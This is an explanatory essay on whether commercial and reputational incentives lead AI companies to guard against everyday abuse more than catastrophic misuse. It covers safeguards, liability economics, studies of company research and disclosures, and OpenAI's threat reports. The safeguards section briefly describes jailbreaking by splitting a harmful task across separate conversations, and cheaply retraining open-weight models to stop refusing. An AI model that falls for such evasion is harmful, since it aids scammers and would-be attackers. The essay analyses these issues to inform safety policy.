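# Whether commercial and reputational incentives steer AI safeguards toward visible everyday abuse

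## The claim and the argument it threatens

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer the public AI models that write text and code, answer technical questions, and produce images and speech. Some people use these models to hurt others. Most of this misuse is common and small in scale, but a very small part of it could in principle cause enormous harm. People who work on AI policy disagree about which kind the companies guard against better, and about whether experience with small-scale misuse prepares anyone for large-scale misuse.

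Everyday abuse means frequent misuse of AI in which each instance harms one or a few people, such as scams, offensive content and sexual deepfakes (fabricated sexual images of real people). In a typical case, a fraudster clones a woman's voice and phones her parents to ask for money. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% of whom said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Nobody has good figures on how common or severe such harms are overall, partly because embarrassed victims keep quiet.

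Catastrophic misuse means rare misuse that could kill thousands of people or do damage on the order of $100 billion. The standard example is a terrorist group with little scientific training using a model to make and release a dangerous virus. No such attack is publicly known, but according to Bengio and colleagues, several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

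The two differ in how much harm each instance does, so everyday abuse can still do a very large amount of harm in total. Some misuse, such as an extortion attack that shuts down a hospital's computers, falls in between.

### What a company can do about misuse

A safeguard is any measure a company takes to stop its AI being misused. The earliest safeguards come before training, when the company can leave material out of the data the model learns from. A model that has seen no virology papers will be worse at virology, and an image generator that has seen no nudity will be worse at fabricating it. During training, the company can teach the model to refuse forbidden requests by having people rate its answers and engineers expose it to known tricks. Users get round these refusals with "jailbreaks", for instance by splitting a harmful task into several innocent-looking questions and asking each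 in a separate conversation.

Once the model is in use, the company can add a classifier, a separate model that flags or blocks forbidden requests or answers. It can also monitor accounts for signs of malicious use and ban offenders, which sometimes catches a pattern that no single request would reveal. It can limit access by keeping the model on its own servers, releasing it in stages, or admitting only vetted customers. Finally, it can put a hidden watermark in the images or text the model produces. A watermark prevents nothing by itself, but it helps others recognise the output as AI-made, though a skilled person can remove it.

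Safeguards can also block legitimate uses. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a filter on virology, which may hinder would-be bioterrorists but also students and the scientists who fight disease. A harmless request that a safeguard wrongly blocks is a false positive, and a company that wants to keep its customers has reason to avoid too many of them. Many safeguards also stop working when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Anyone can then run a private copy without the developer's classifiers and account bans, and a small team can cheaply train the model to stop refusing.

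Safeguards also differ in how many kinds of misuse they address. Removing nude images from the training data does nothing about pathogens, but a team that monitors accounts and has the authority to close them could help against both kinds of misuse.

### The inoculation argument

According to the inoculation argument, dealing with minor misuse of AI builds defences that will also stop catastrophic misuse, just as a vaccine exposes the body to something mild so that it can later resist something dangerous. The argument depends on four premises.

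1. Frequency: minor misuse happens often, so defenders get plenty of practice.
2. Response: defenders, who include governments, banks and ordinary users as well as AI companies, react to it by building defences.
3. Carry-over: those defences also work, to a useful degree, against catastrophic misuse.
4. Timing: they are in place before somebody attempts a catastrophic attack with a sufficiently capable model.

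Hardly anyone sets the argument out in full. Large parts of it, though, underlie some influential thinking about how to release AI safely.

OpenAI has long defended what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing models in steps and using what it learns from real use to improve the next model's safeguards. *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) argues that laboratory tests cannot predict all the ways people will abuse a system. The company therefore wants safeguards that address actual misuse, "not just theories about what misuse might look like", and it adds that society needs time to adjust. According to OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse*, abuse of its early models often took different forms from the ones its staff had feared most.

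OpenAI's later statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, bases the doctrine on a view of how AI progresses. The company used to expect a sudden jump from toy systems to world-changing ones. If AI progressed that way, developers would learn little from early releases, and it would be sensible to treat current systems with far more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early text generator that it at first held back. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and it concludes that deployment aids safety because developers can learn from each system how to secure the next. The company's main safety page, *Safety at every step*, still pointed readers to this statement in August 2026.

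The argument depends on continuity. If a new model can do something dangerous that its predecessor could not do at all, experience with the predecessor may be of little use. OpenAI describes experience carrying over from one model to the next. It does not argue there for the further claim that experience also carries over from one kind of misuse to another, such as from scams to pathogens.

Bernardi and colleagues look beyond the companies to society as a whole. They define adaptation as whatever reduces the harm from an AI capability once it exists and has spread. For example, if AI is used to tailor fraudulent emails to a firm's employees, the firm can make their contact details harder to find, train them to recognise such messages, or plant false documents on its servers so that a successful thief gets less of value. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which society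 identifies and assesses risks, works out possible responses, puts the suitable ones into practice, and measures whether they work. They define resilience as the capacity to keep this cycle going.

This suggests that work on everyday abuse could carry over more plausibly through institutions than through technical safeguards. Training against fraudulent email will not stop an epidemic, but an office that collects reports of AI incidents, and officials used to acting on them, might help with a very different threat. The historical precedents are less encouraging. Bernardi and colleagues point to road deaths and smoking in the United Kingdom, both of which fell over time, and note that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Deaths from cars and cigarettes accumulate gradually, which gives society time to learn, but a single attack with an engineered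 virus would leave very little time.

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the policy researcher Helen Toner, also concerns time. Toner observes that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any given level of ability falls fast. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good laptop only a couple of years later. Toner concludes that trying to keep a dangerous ability out of the wrong hands forever would become more and more invasive and would fail anyway. Society does get an "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do, and they can screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, or help power companies and hospitals secure their networks.

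Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open release, and better tests can lengthen it by showing earlier that a dangerous capability is coming. Toner judged that the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices create known pathogens. The warning in that case came from capability tests and did not require an incident. Toner's proposal therefore depends heavily on timing, but it could still work even if defenders learned nothing from everyday abuse.

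Commentators disagree about whether the buffers are long enough, most sharply over hacking. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a June 2026 warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries) to mean that the agencies no longer think AI's offensive abilities can be confined to benign users. The newsletter Interconnects, in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, had earlier resisted similar alarm over Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. It objected that calls to restrict open models reduced many unknowns to one simple policy, which might itself weaken cybersecurity.

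None of these writers believes that minor incidents alone will produce adequate safeguards. OpenAI wants to act "before risks fully materialize" and to test for dangers that nobody has yet seen in real use. Bernardi and colleagues grant that some adaptation happens spontaneously but think it usually takes deliberate planning. Toner calls for several large and urgent projects, and warns that even these might fail if AI advances very quickly. An objection to their views would therefore have to show that deliberate efforts are also skewed toward visible everyday abuse, not just that inoculation isn't automatic.

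### The claim about incentives

The claim about incentives is roughly that AI companies defend more against misuse that embarrasses them than against rare misuse that could kill many people. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) makes the closely related argument that competition rewards companies for fixing the frequent failures that put customers off, while work on rare catastrophes brings no reliable advantage. Trout writes more about accidents than misuse, and works for an AI insurance firm, which has an interest in the compulsory catastrophe insurance that the article recommends.

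The claim first challenges the premise about how companies respond to minor misuse, not the premise about how frequent it is. On this view, companies do respond, but to blame, and only some harms lead to blame. A sexual image that a well-known chatbot has just posted in public is easy to trace to the chatbot's maker, but a scam email usually isn't, whichever model wrote it. Bengio and colleagues argue more generally that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If so, even very common abuse may give companies little practice when nobody can attribute it to them.

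Defences also carry over less well to other harms, because a company that responds to scandals will build defences against whatever caused the last one. How much this matters depends on how specialised defences are, and many look fairly specialised. When Bengio and colleagues list ways society could withstand AI-related harms, they put DNA screening and vaccine stockpiles under biological attacks, offline backups under cyberattacks, and media literacy under deepfakes and manipulation. Only a few entries, including outside audits, incident response plans and insurance, apply to harms in general. They add that there is little concrete evidence on how well any of these measures work against AI-related harms.

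It is easy to run together three versions of the claim, which need different evidence:

- Companies spend more on everyday abuse. This could be true without any bias, since millions of small cases take more staff to handle than a handful of alarming ones. It also does the least damage to the inoculation argument, because some of the money may go on monitoring that serves both purposes.
- Companies respond faster to everyday abuse. Here one would compare the delay between a warning and a safeguard. For catastrophic misuse the warning has to be a worrying test result, as there has been no attack from which to start the clock. Slowness of this kind threatens the premise about timing too.
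- Companies protect better against everyday abuse. This is the version that would hurt the inoculation argument most. It is a matter of results, such as how often a determined user gets past the safeguards, and a company could spend heavily and react within days and still do badly.

Scorecards are only weak evidence of how well companies protect against misuse. In the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven of nine companies got a better grade for "current harms" than for "existential safety", and the other two failed both. But the existential category mostly concerns keeping control of very advanced AI, not preventing misuse, and "current harms" includes privacy and military contracts. Outside reviewers gave the grades, though Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned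 for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk.

Other critics make the opposite complaint, that companies dwell on speculative catastrophes and neglect the harm their products do now. Strauss, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, argue that company research has paid less attention to problems such as bias in deployed systems as commercial aims and worries about existential risk have taken over. The companies' own safety frameworks lend the complaint some support. These are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and which safeguards they trigger. Most list biological and cyber threats, and Bengio and colleagues observe that intimate imagery gets less emphasis. Both complaints can be right, because a company may well write mostly about pathogens in its research and policies while its engineers work mostly on safeguards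 against whatever abuse has recently been in the news.

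## Why companies might guard against scandals first

Here, a scandal is an episode of everyday abuse that the public blames on a company. Four mechanisms could lead a company to guard against scandals before catastrophic misuse. First, a company cannot lose more than it owns, so it would lose less from an enormous disaster than society would. Second, frequent abuse produces data for building safeguards, but catastrophic misuse is so rare that it produces hardly any. Third, because such misuse almost never happens, nobody can see a safeguard against it succeed. Fourth, managers favour work whose results they can measure.

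### A company cannot lose more than it owns

Lawyers call a party "judgment proof" if it cannot pay the full damages it owes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how this affects the care people take. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes them liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes them liable for $30,000, since either would take everything they have. Likewise, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of losses.

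In Shavell's model, a party chooses how much care to take. That care costs x, an accident causes a loss L, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. Society does best when x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected loss, is as small as possible. But a party whose assets y are smaller than L never pays more than y for an accident. If it is risk-neutral, it minimises x + p(x)y instead, so it takes too little care. If y is small enough, it takes no care at all.

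*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who applies this reasoning to AI. Ball imagines that someone uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic is worth $800 billion, so lawsuits would bankrupt it long before they covered the harm. Ball concludes that AI companies have "little incentive" to avoid catastrophes if doing so costs them real money today.

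Baker accepts the structure of the argument but thinks "little" is too strong, because losing the whole company is still a large loss. Suppose the chance of the attack is 1 in 10,000 and the most the company can lose is $400 billion. Preventing the attack is then worth $500 million to society and $40 million to the company. The gap in spending is narrower, because the first dollars spent on safety usually achieve the most. In Baker's illustrative example with diminishing returns, the company would spend $13.3 million, more than a third of the $35.2 million society would want, even though its stake is only about a twelfth of society's.

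Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, argues that liability directly addresses the core problem, which is that developers create risks that other people bear. But liability alone can only do so much, because a company can't pay more than it has (the judgment-proof problem). *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) therefore proposes that if one leading AI company causes a catastrophe it can't pay for, the others should pay the rest. This would give them a financial reason to monitor one another and share safety tools. However, companies might take more risks if their rivals share the bill. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the rivals pay only after the responsible company has exhausted its own funds. Since this wouldn't change the most a company could lose from its own catastrophe, most of the benefit would have to come from the monitoring.

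An older remedy is to make companies insure against the full loss, so that they pay for the whole risk through their premiums. Few would buy such a policy by choice. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses they would never have had to pay. Compulsory insurance works well in the model if insurers can observe how careful a company is and set the price accordingly. If they can't, full cover removes the company's reason to be careful. Insurers may not know enough about AI to do this yet. According to EconoFact, an economics publication, they often lack reliable data on AI incidents and fear that the losses could be extremely large.

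Trout adds that companies in any industry may give less weight to a possible disaster because they expect the government to bail them out. Concern for reputation also does less to prevent carelessness in AI than one might think. After an "AI Three Mile Island", named after the American nuclear accident of 1979, the public might turn against the whole industry. The careless company would then bear only part of the reputational damage, and its competitors would bear the rest.

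### The ranking depends on attribution

All this explains why a company might spend too little on preventing catastrophes, but not why it would put scandals first. An example with invented numbers shows what else has to be true.

A hypothetical AI company is worth $800 billion and suffers ten scandals a year, each costing it $50 million in lost customers, legal fees and staff time. One safeguard would stop 60% of them, saving the company $300 million a year. The company's model also creates a 0.1% chance each year of a catastrophe that does $5 trillion of damage, and a second safeguard would halve that chance.

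The second safeguard spares society $2.5 billion a year in expected damage (0.05% of $5 trillion). The company can lose only $800 billion, so the safeguard is worth $400 million a year to it (0.05% of $800 billion). That is about a sixth of its value to society, but still more than the $300 million the first safeguard is worth to the company. If the two cost the same and the company can afford only one, it will protect against the catastrophe. But it will refuse to pay $1 billion for that safeguard, even though society would gain from the purchase. Here the judgment-proof problem makes the company spend too little but doesn't change its priorities.

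The calculation assumes that investigators always trace the catastrophe to the company's model. If they succeed only half the time, the second safeguard is worth $200 million to the company, and the safeguard against scandals ranks first. The ranking changes when investigators succeed less than 75% of the time.

Legal economists have often treated insolvency and escape from identification as one problem. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose separating the "judgment proof" injurer, who cannot pay in full, from the "disappearing defendant", who is not identified. The distinction is useful because insolvency only limits the most a company can lose, while poor attribution lowers the expected loss from harms of any size, including those the company could easily pay for.

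The legal rule matters too. The figures so far assume strict liability, under which a company pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Shavell showed that judgment-proof parties have a sharper incentive under negligence, because proper care frees them from liability altogether instead of just making an accident less likely. If courts counted the second safeguard as proper care, adopting it would remove the company's entire expected liability. Its yearly value to the company would then be twice as high:

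| Chance of attribution | Value under strict liability | Value under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $400 million | $800 million |
| 75% | $300 million | $600 million |
| 50% | $200 million | $400 million |
| 25% | $100 million | $200 million |

The safeguard against scandals is still worth $300 million, so under a negligence rule the company would guard against the catastrophe first until attribution falls below 37.5%. This assumes that courts know which safeguards to demand and that a careful company would survive the catastrophe. But customers and governments might well destroy the company whatever a court decided.

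Other changes to the numbers can also flip the ranking. Under strict liability with perfect attribution, scandals come first if the yearly chance of catastrophe is below 0.075%, or if the company stands to lose less than $600 billion. Baker's ceiling of $400 billion would therefore be enough by itself to put scandals first. Baker chose that figure because much of a company's market value is goodwill, so a claim for half that value would already bankrupt it. But shareholders lose $800 billion when their $800 billion company goes bankrupt, however little of it reaches the victims, so $800 billion seems the better measure of the owners' potential loss.

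A scandal may hurt its victims much more than it costs the company, but in the example each scandal would have to do over $400 million of harm before society preferred the first safeguard.

It is hard to know how reliably investigators could trace a catastrophe to a particular company's model. A terrorist might have consulted several companies' models, or used a private copy of a model with published weights, and might leave no records. But governments would investigate thousands of deaths far more thoroughly than the police investigate a typical scam, and companies that run models on their own servers may have logs. Attribution could easily be better for a catastrophe than for most everyday abuse. Companies therefore have an incentive to guard against whatever misuse people can trace to them, whether everyday or catastrophic.

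### Rare misuse teaches a company little

The company in the example knows all its numbers. A real company can learn from experience what scandals cost, but it has no record of catastrophes to calculate their yearly chance from. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unmitigated?* that many AI risks have no base rates because they have not yet happened. Even where incidents have occurred, AI systems change so quickly that the past is a poor guide to future harm.

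A shortage of real cases makes safeguards against biological attacks harder to build than safeguards against scams. To train a classifier, a company needs examples of forbidden and permitted requests, and scammers supply many of the forbidden kind. Staff can label thousands of real cases, train the classifier on most of them, and use the rest to measure how many scams it catches. When scammers change their methods, their requests provide new examples. For biological attacks, the company has to pay experts to invent suspicious requests, and it cannot check whether a real attacker would write anything similar.

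False positives are also harder to justify commercially when the abuse is rare. Suppose a service has 100 million users and a classifier that flags 99% of scammers and 0.1% of everyone else. If 100,000 users are scammers, it will flag about 99,000 of them and 100,000 innocent people, so about half its flags are correct. If ten users are planning a biological attack, an equally accurate classifier for attackers will flag nine or ten of them and about 100,000 innocent people. The second classifier could still be worth far more to society, but the company annoys about 100,000 innocent customers either way and may never find out which flagged users were attackers.

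Even if a safeguard against catastrophe works, the company will struggle to see that it does. In the example, the first safeguard cuts scandals from ten a year to four, which anyone would notice by the end of the first year. The second cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%. Over a decade, this raises the chance of seeing no catastrophe from 99.0% to 99.5%, so ten years without one would be almost no evidence that the money was well spent. By a common statistical rule of thumb, the company would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the yearly chance was below 0.1%.

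People also tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. Trout lists this tendency, availability bias, among the distortions at work in the AI industry. An executive who spent last month apologising for deepfakes may therefore judge them more likely than harms that are harder to call to mind.

Companies can work around the problem by hiring people to try to break their safeguards, studying suspicious requests that led to no harm, and testing what their models can do. Toner observed that in biology, capability tests gave a warning without any incident. These methods produce numbers that a company can track and try to improve, which weakens both mechanisms. However, the numbers measure success against testers, and a company can only guess how closely its testers resemble the rare person who would attempt an attack.

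### Managers favour what they can measure

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled employees who have more than one task. An employer can reward only what it can measure, so a strong reward for a task that is easy to measure will draw effort away from one that isn't. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may neglect whatever the tests leave out. At an AI company, a manager might have a target for reducing user reports of deepfakes. A target for reducing biological attacks would be pointless, since the number would be zero whether or not the manager did anything.

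The unmeasured task does not have to be neglected. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that employers sometimes do better to weaken the rewards for measurable work, or to give the two kinds of task to different people. An AI company can split the work by setting up a separate team for catastrophic misuse, whose members do not compete with colleagues on a count of deepfakes. Outsiders know little about how AI companies reward their safety staff, so they can only guess how strongly this mechanism operates.

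Work on preventing catastrophes can also be good publicity. Anthropic has a "red team" that tries to break the company's own models, and *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025) describes the team as also improving the company's reputation for safety. Concern for reputation can therefore favour work on catastrophic misuse if customers, staff or governments can see the work and care about it. The resulting safeguards may still be weak, because people may be able to judge whether a company takes a danger seriously but not whether it has dealt with it.

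### What companies study

The best way to test these mechanisms would be to compare what companies spend on each kind of safeguard, but companies seldom publish those figures. Researchers have counted other things instead, such as papers.

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) reviewed research that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 papers relevant to preventing large-scale misuse or accidents, and sorted them by approach. The largest group, 31 papers, was on better ways to train models on human feedback. Another 19 were on explaining how models work internally, nine were on tests for dangerous capabilities, and only two were on "unlearning", which means deliberately making a model worse at certain dangerous tasks.

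Delaney and colleagues also considered how each approach could help a company's reputation, its compliance with regulation, and the usefulness of its products. The most popular approach, training on human feedback, improves the product by making chatbots more helpful. It also protects the company's reputation by making them less likely to offend people, which prevents embarrassing incidents.

This fits the claim about incentives only loosely. The study left out research relevant only to small-scale harm, so it cannot show how companies divided their effort between everyday abuse and catastrophic misuse. Many of the papers concerned models that might misbehave on their own, without a malicious user. Companies also have good reasons to keep some work secret, since a paper on how a safeguard works may help people get past it. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it ends in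 July 2024, before companies added the biological safeguards that Bengio and colleagues describe.

Delaney and colleagues also deliberately left values out of their analysis. They note that wanting to reduce large-scale AI risks was an important motive for the founders of all three companies, and this could lead a company to do more than its commercial incentives require. They add that the companies may become more driven by profit as the financial stakes grow.

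Strauss and colleagues found something closer to the opposite bias. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies and six American universities, and used an OpenAI model to help classify 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. They searched titles and abstracts for words associated with high-stakes problems in products already in use, such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial advice, copyright and false answers. Only 4% of the corporate papers addressed these problems.

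The share at the universities was only 6%, so it is hard to blame commercial incentives for most of the neglect. But Strauss and colleagues point out that academics have little access to data on how people use the products, so the universities may neglect the subject for a different reason. Several of the topics also don't involve misuse. A chatbot that gives a patient wrong advice is malfunctioning, and safeguards against scammers or terrorists would not prevent that.

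Counting papers may be an especially bad way to measure how hard companies work to prevent scandals. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have economic and reputational reasons to play down the risks of their own products. A company that fears a scandal might therefore fix the problem without publishing anything about it, whereas it could publish a paper about a hypothetical pathogen without embarrassment. If so, the incentive to avoid scandals would produce more safeguards against everyday abuse and fewer papers about it.

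### What companies disclose

Saeri and colleagues examined the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and another 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They searched 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, for signs that the company acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. A language model did the first round of coding, and people checked every classification.

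Among the largest 100 companies, 41% acknowledged discrimination as an AI risk, more than any other risk. Weapons and cyberattacks were acknowledged by 35%, fraud and scams by 29%, and toxic content, which includes hate speech and pornography, by only 9%, while 32% acknowledged no AI risk. For the largest 1,000 companies, Saeri and colleagues estimate 16% for weapons and cyberattacks and 11% for fraud and scams, with overlapping margins of error.

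These figures don't necessarily mean that companies worry at least as much about catastrophes as about everyday abuse, because the category of weapons and cyberattacks includes cheap malware as well as biological weapons. A bank that fears becoming a victim of hackers is counted in the same way as a developer that fears its model will help terrorists. Only 13 of the largest 100 companies develop general-purpose AI models, though 53 build AI systems for particular uses. A separate category for AI capabilities that could enable mass harm is closer to catastrophic misuse, although it also covers AI systems that cause harm on their own. Four of the 100 companies acknowledged this risk.

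Saeri and colleagues also compared the companies' acknowledgements with the views of 272 experts on how severe each risk was. They found no clear relationship (a correlation of −0.16, with a margin of error from −0.54 to 0.28). The companies did not systematically favour either the risks that experts considered minor or those they considered serious.

Companies that acknowledge a risk also may not spend money on reducing it. Of the largest 100 companies, 71 reported some measure to reduce AI risks, but they rarely said which risk it addressed. The sample contains only listed companies, so it omits OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, whose safeguards matter most here.

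Companies that file reports with the US securities regulator must disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared these disclosures with harms that had occurred. It matched 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases with the filings of the companies that had provided or used the systems. For 1,901 incidents, a company had filed reports both before and after. In half of these cases, neither the report in force at the time nor the next one mentioned that type of risk.

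Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk in 67% of cases where a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but in only 2% of cases where the harm fell on society at large, such as disinformation or damage to independent news media. Allmendinger and colleagues infer that harms enter the filings mainly when they threaten the company's finances. They could not see the costs, however, so some harms may have cost the companies money and still gone unmentioned.

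Fraud, the most telling case, is common, yet companies never disclosed the risk in 42% of fraud incidents. In most fraud incidents, someone had misused a company's system, for instance to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook, and the victims bore the loss. American law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post. As in the invented example with attribution set low, the abuse is frequent but nobody makes the company pay for it, so the company has little commercial reason to build a safeguard against scams.

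Companies can change course under pressure. Allmendinger and colleagues note that Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement, and that Snap added safeguards to its chatbot, My AI. In their view, such changes followed pressure from regulators, courts or the press, and disclosure itself did little to prompt them. Only 1% of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise its next filing to refer specifically to the incident.

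The study has weaknesses that matter for the comparison with catastrophic misuse. The databases rely on media coverage, so they overrepresent incidents that attract attention, and they contain no case of catastrophic misuse. The matched sample also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

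## OpenAI's monitoring for abuse since 2020

Both disclosure studies leave out OpenAI, but the company has published its own history of how its defences changed once people began to abuse its models. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) covers roughly the first two years after June 2020, when OpenAI began letting outside developers build applications on GPT-3, an early text generator. The company had studied malicious uses of AI since 2018, particularly influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion). It therefore aimed its rules and monitoring at the misuse it expected from this research, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, a model that writes code.

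OpenAI stopped hundreds of people and groups who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than it had expected. Some tried to generate spam for dubious medical products, and others used the model to role-play racist fantasies. OpenAI had either not foreseen these uses or not expected them to be so common, and it adjusted its monitoring to catch them. It admitted that it had sometimes been slow to act when it had no clear policy on a type of misuse.

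OpenAI also capped the length of GPT-3's output because it expected misuse to resemble past influence operations, which had relied on people writing long misleading articles. A pilot study then found that such caps had little effect on violations of the company's rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts promoting other misleading content might be the greater danger.

### Learning from data also favours frequent abuse

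This is a documented case of observed abuse steering a company's defences, as the inoculation argument requires. Fear of scandal explains only part of it. Racist output would obviously embarrass OpenAI, but few people would trace an advertisement for a dubious pill to GPT-3, and OpenAI lost faith in length limits because of a pilot study. However, this account comes from OpenAI itself, and companies prefer to attribute changes to what they learned rather than to embarrassment.

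Which motive was stronger may not matter much for catastrophic misuse. Such misuse produces hardly any data, so even a company that did not care about its reputation could come to focus its safeguards on everyday abuse, unless it deliberately assigned people to work on dangers it had not yet seen.

In a more recent case, OpenAI responded both to what it had learned and to public pressure. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. DW reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, told the Canadian government in a letter that an automated system had flagged the account and staff had reviewed it. They had not found the credible and imminent planning that the company's rules required for a referral.

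OpenAI had since made these rules more flexible, because a user may be planning violence without mentioning a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the same account to the police. The letter came 16 days after the shooting, but work on the new criteria had begun "several months" before the letter, so the company evidently started before any scandal. After the scandal, OpenAI met with Canadian ministers and then also promised the police a direct point of contact, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds at which its automated systems flag violence.

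### What OpenAI reports now

OpenAI's monitoring has grown far beyond its early system. By May 2024, the company was using dedicated moderation models to look for abuse, and GPT-4 to help write its content rules and decide whether material broke them (OpenAI, 2024). It had also published findings with Microsoft about state-backed groups that abused its technology.

Since February 2024, the company has published threat reports on groups it has caught and banned. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published in June, described ten cases, including influence operations, cyber threats and social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access). OpenAI says that every operation it disrupts helps it refine its defences. An October report with the same title (OpenAI, 2025) put the total so far at more than 40 networks.

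Five reports from 2026 add 13 cases:

- OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, has four influence operations, two scams, and a group probably based in China that approached American officials and policy analysts with suspicious offers of consulting work.
- OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), from June, has two Chinese influence operations.
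- OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), from July, concerns a scam network in Cambodia.
- OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), from August, concerns the promotion of a supposed think tank.
- OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, has one Russian and one Iranian influence operation. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the Russian group ran a fake research centre whose Latin American employees apparently had no idea whom they were working for.

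Nine of the 13 cases are influence operations, a kind of misuse that OpenAI had expected from the start. None involves a biological attack or anything else on a catastrophic scale.

The company publishes much larger numbers for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house, between January and June 2026, or about 700 a day. A threat report may treat a whole network of accounts as one case, while a child safety report may concern a single image, so the totals don't show how OpenAI divides its effort. They do reflect different kinds of work, since software can search for well-defined material at enormous scale, but people have to piece together what an organised group is doing.

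OpenAI also chooses which investigations to publish, and its interests may affect the choice. One campaign in the June report blamed data centres for rising electricity prices, and the other attacked American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI found no evidence that the first had spread beyond its own accounts, and it put the second in the lowest of six impact categories. It also described a connected group of X accounts that falsely claimed someone had compromised ChatGPT users' data, although none of those posts seemed to come from OpenAI's models. A company that depends on data centres and on its users' trust had good reason to publicise these findings. The threat reports are therefore better evidence of which kinds of abuse OpenAI can find than of how common each kind is.

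### Which parts carry over

The monitoring system has several parts, and some would help much more than others against catastrophic misuse.

Of the safeguards against everyday abuse, logs are probably the most useful for dealing with other kinds of abuse. Records of what users asked are as useful for investigating a poisoning as a fraud, and good logs would also make attribution easier. In the first half of 2026, governments sent OpenAI 146 requests for the content of users' data and 28 emergency requests. After the Tumbler Ridge attacker's name became public, the company found a second account and gave it to the police.

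However, logs are mostly useful after the event, and each company sees only its own part of the activity. OpenAI noted in October 2025 that it was increasingly catching groups that seemed to use several AI models. The February 2026 report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, from which OpenAI inferred that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

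Account bans apply to every kind of misuse but don't affect every abuser equally. A scam network needs translations and new messages every day, so losing its accounts disrupts its business. Someone who wanted twenty answers about a pathogen may already have them by the time the ban arrives. If not, they can open a new account or try a competitor's model. The Tumbler Ridge attacker used a second account even though, as O'Leary acknowledged, OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return.

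Investigators looking for one crime sometimes uncover another. The accounts that held evidence of the Cambodian network's scams also contained records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines, and conversations about apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI considered these records and conversations consistent with human trafficking, though it could not establish what had happened to any particular worker. Staff may need new expertise to recognise other kinds of abuse. OpenAI had to bring in mental health and behavioural specialists to help assess difficult conversations about violence, and someone who can spot a forged lawyer's licence may not be able to tell a bioterrorist's question from a virology student's.

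Links with other companies have greatly helped OpenAI act against scams and propaganda. A lead from WhatsApp started the Cambodian investigation, and one from Meta, WhatsApp's owner, led OpenAI to a single ChatGPT account used to write pro-Russian articles about Africa. Meta could help because the articles appeared on Facebook pages, but someone planning a biological attack would have no reason to post about it there. Useful leads would more likely come from firms that sell synthetic DNA or laboratory equipment, so OpenAI would need to build new relationships with them. Its experience sharing evidence with outsiders might make this easier.

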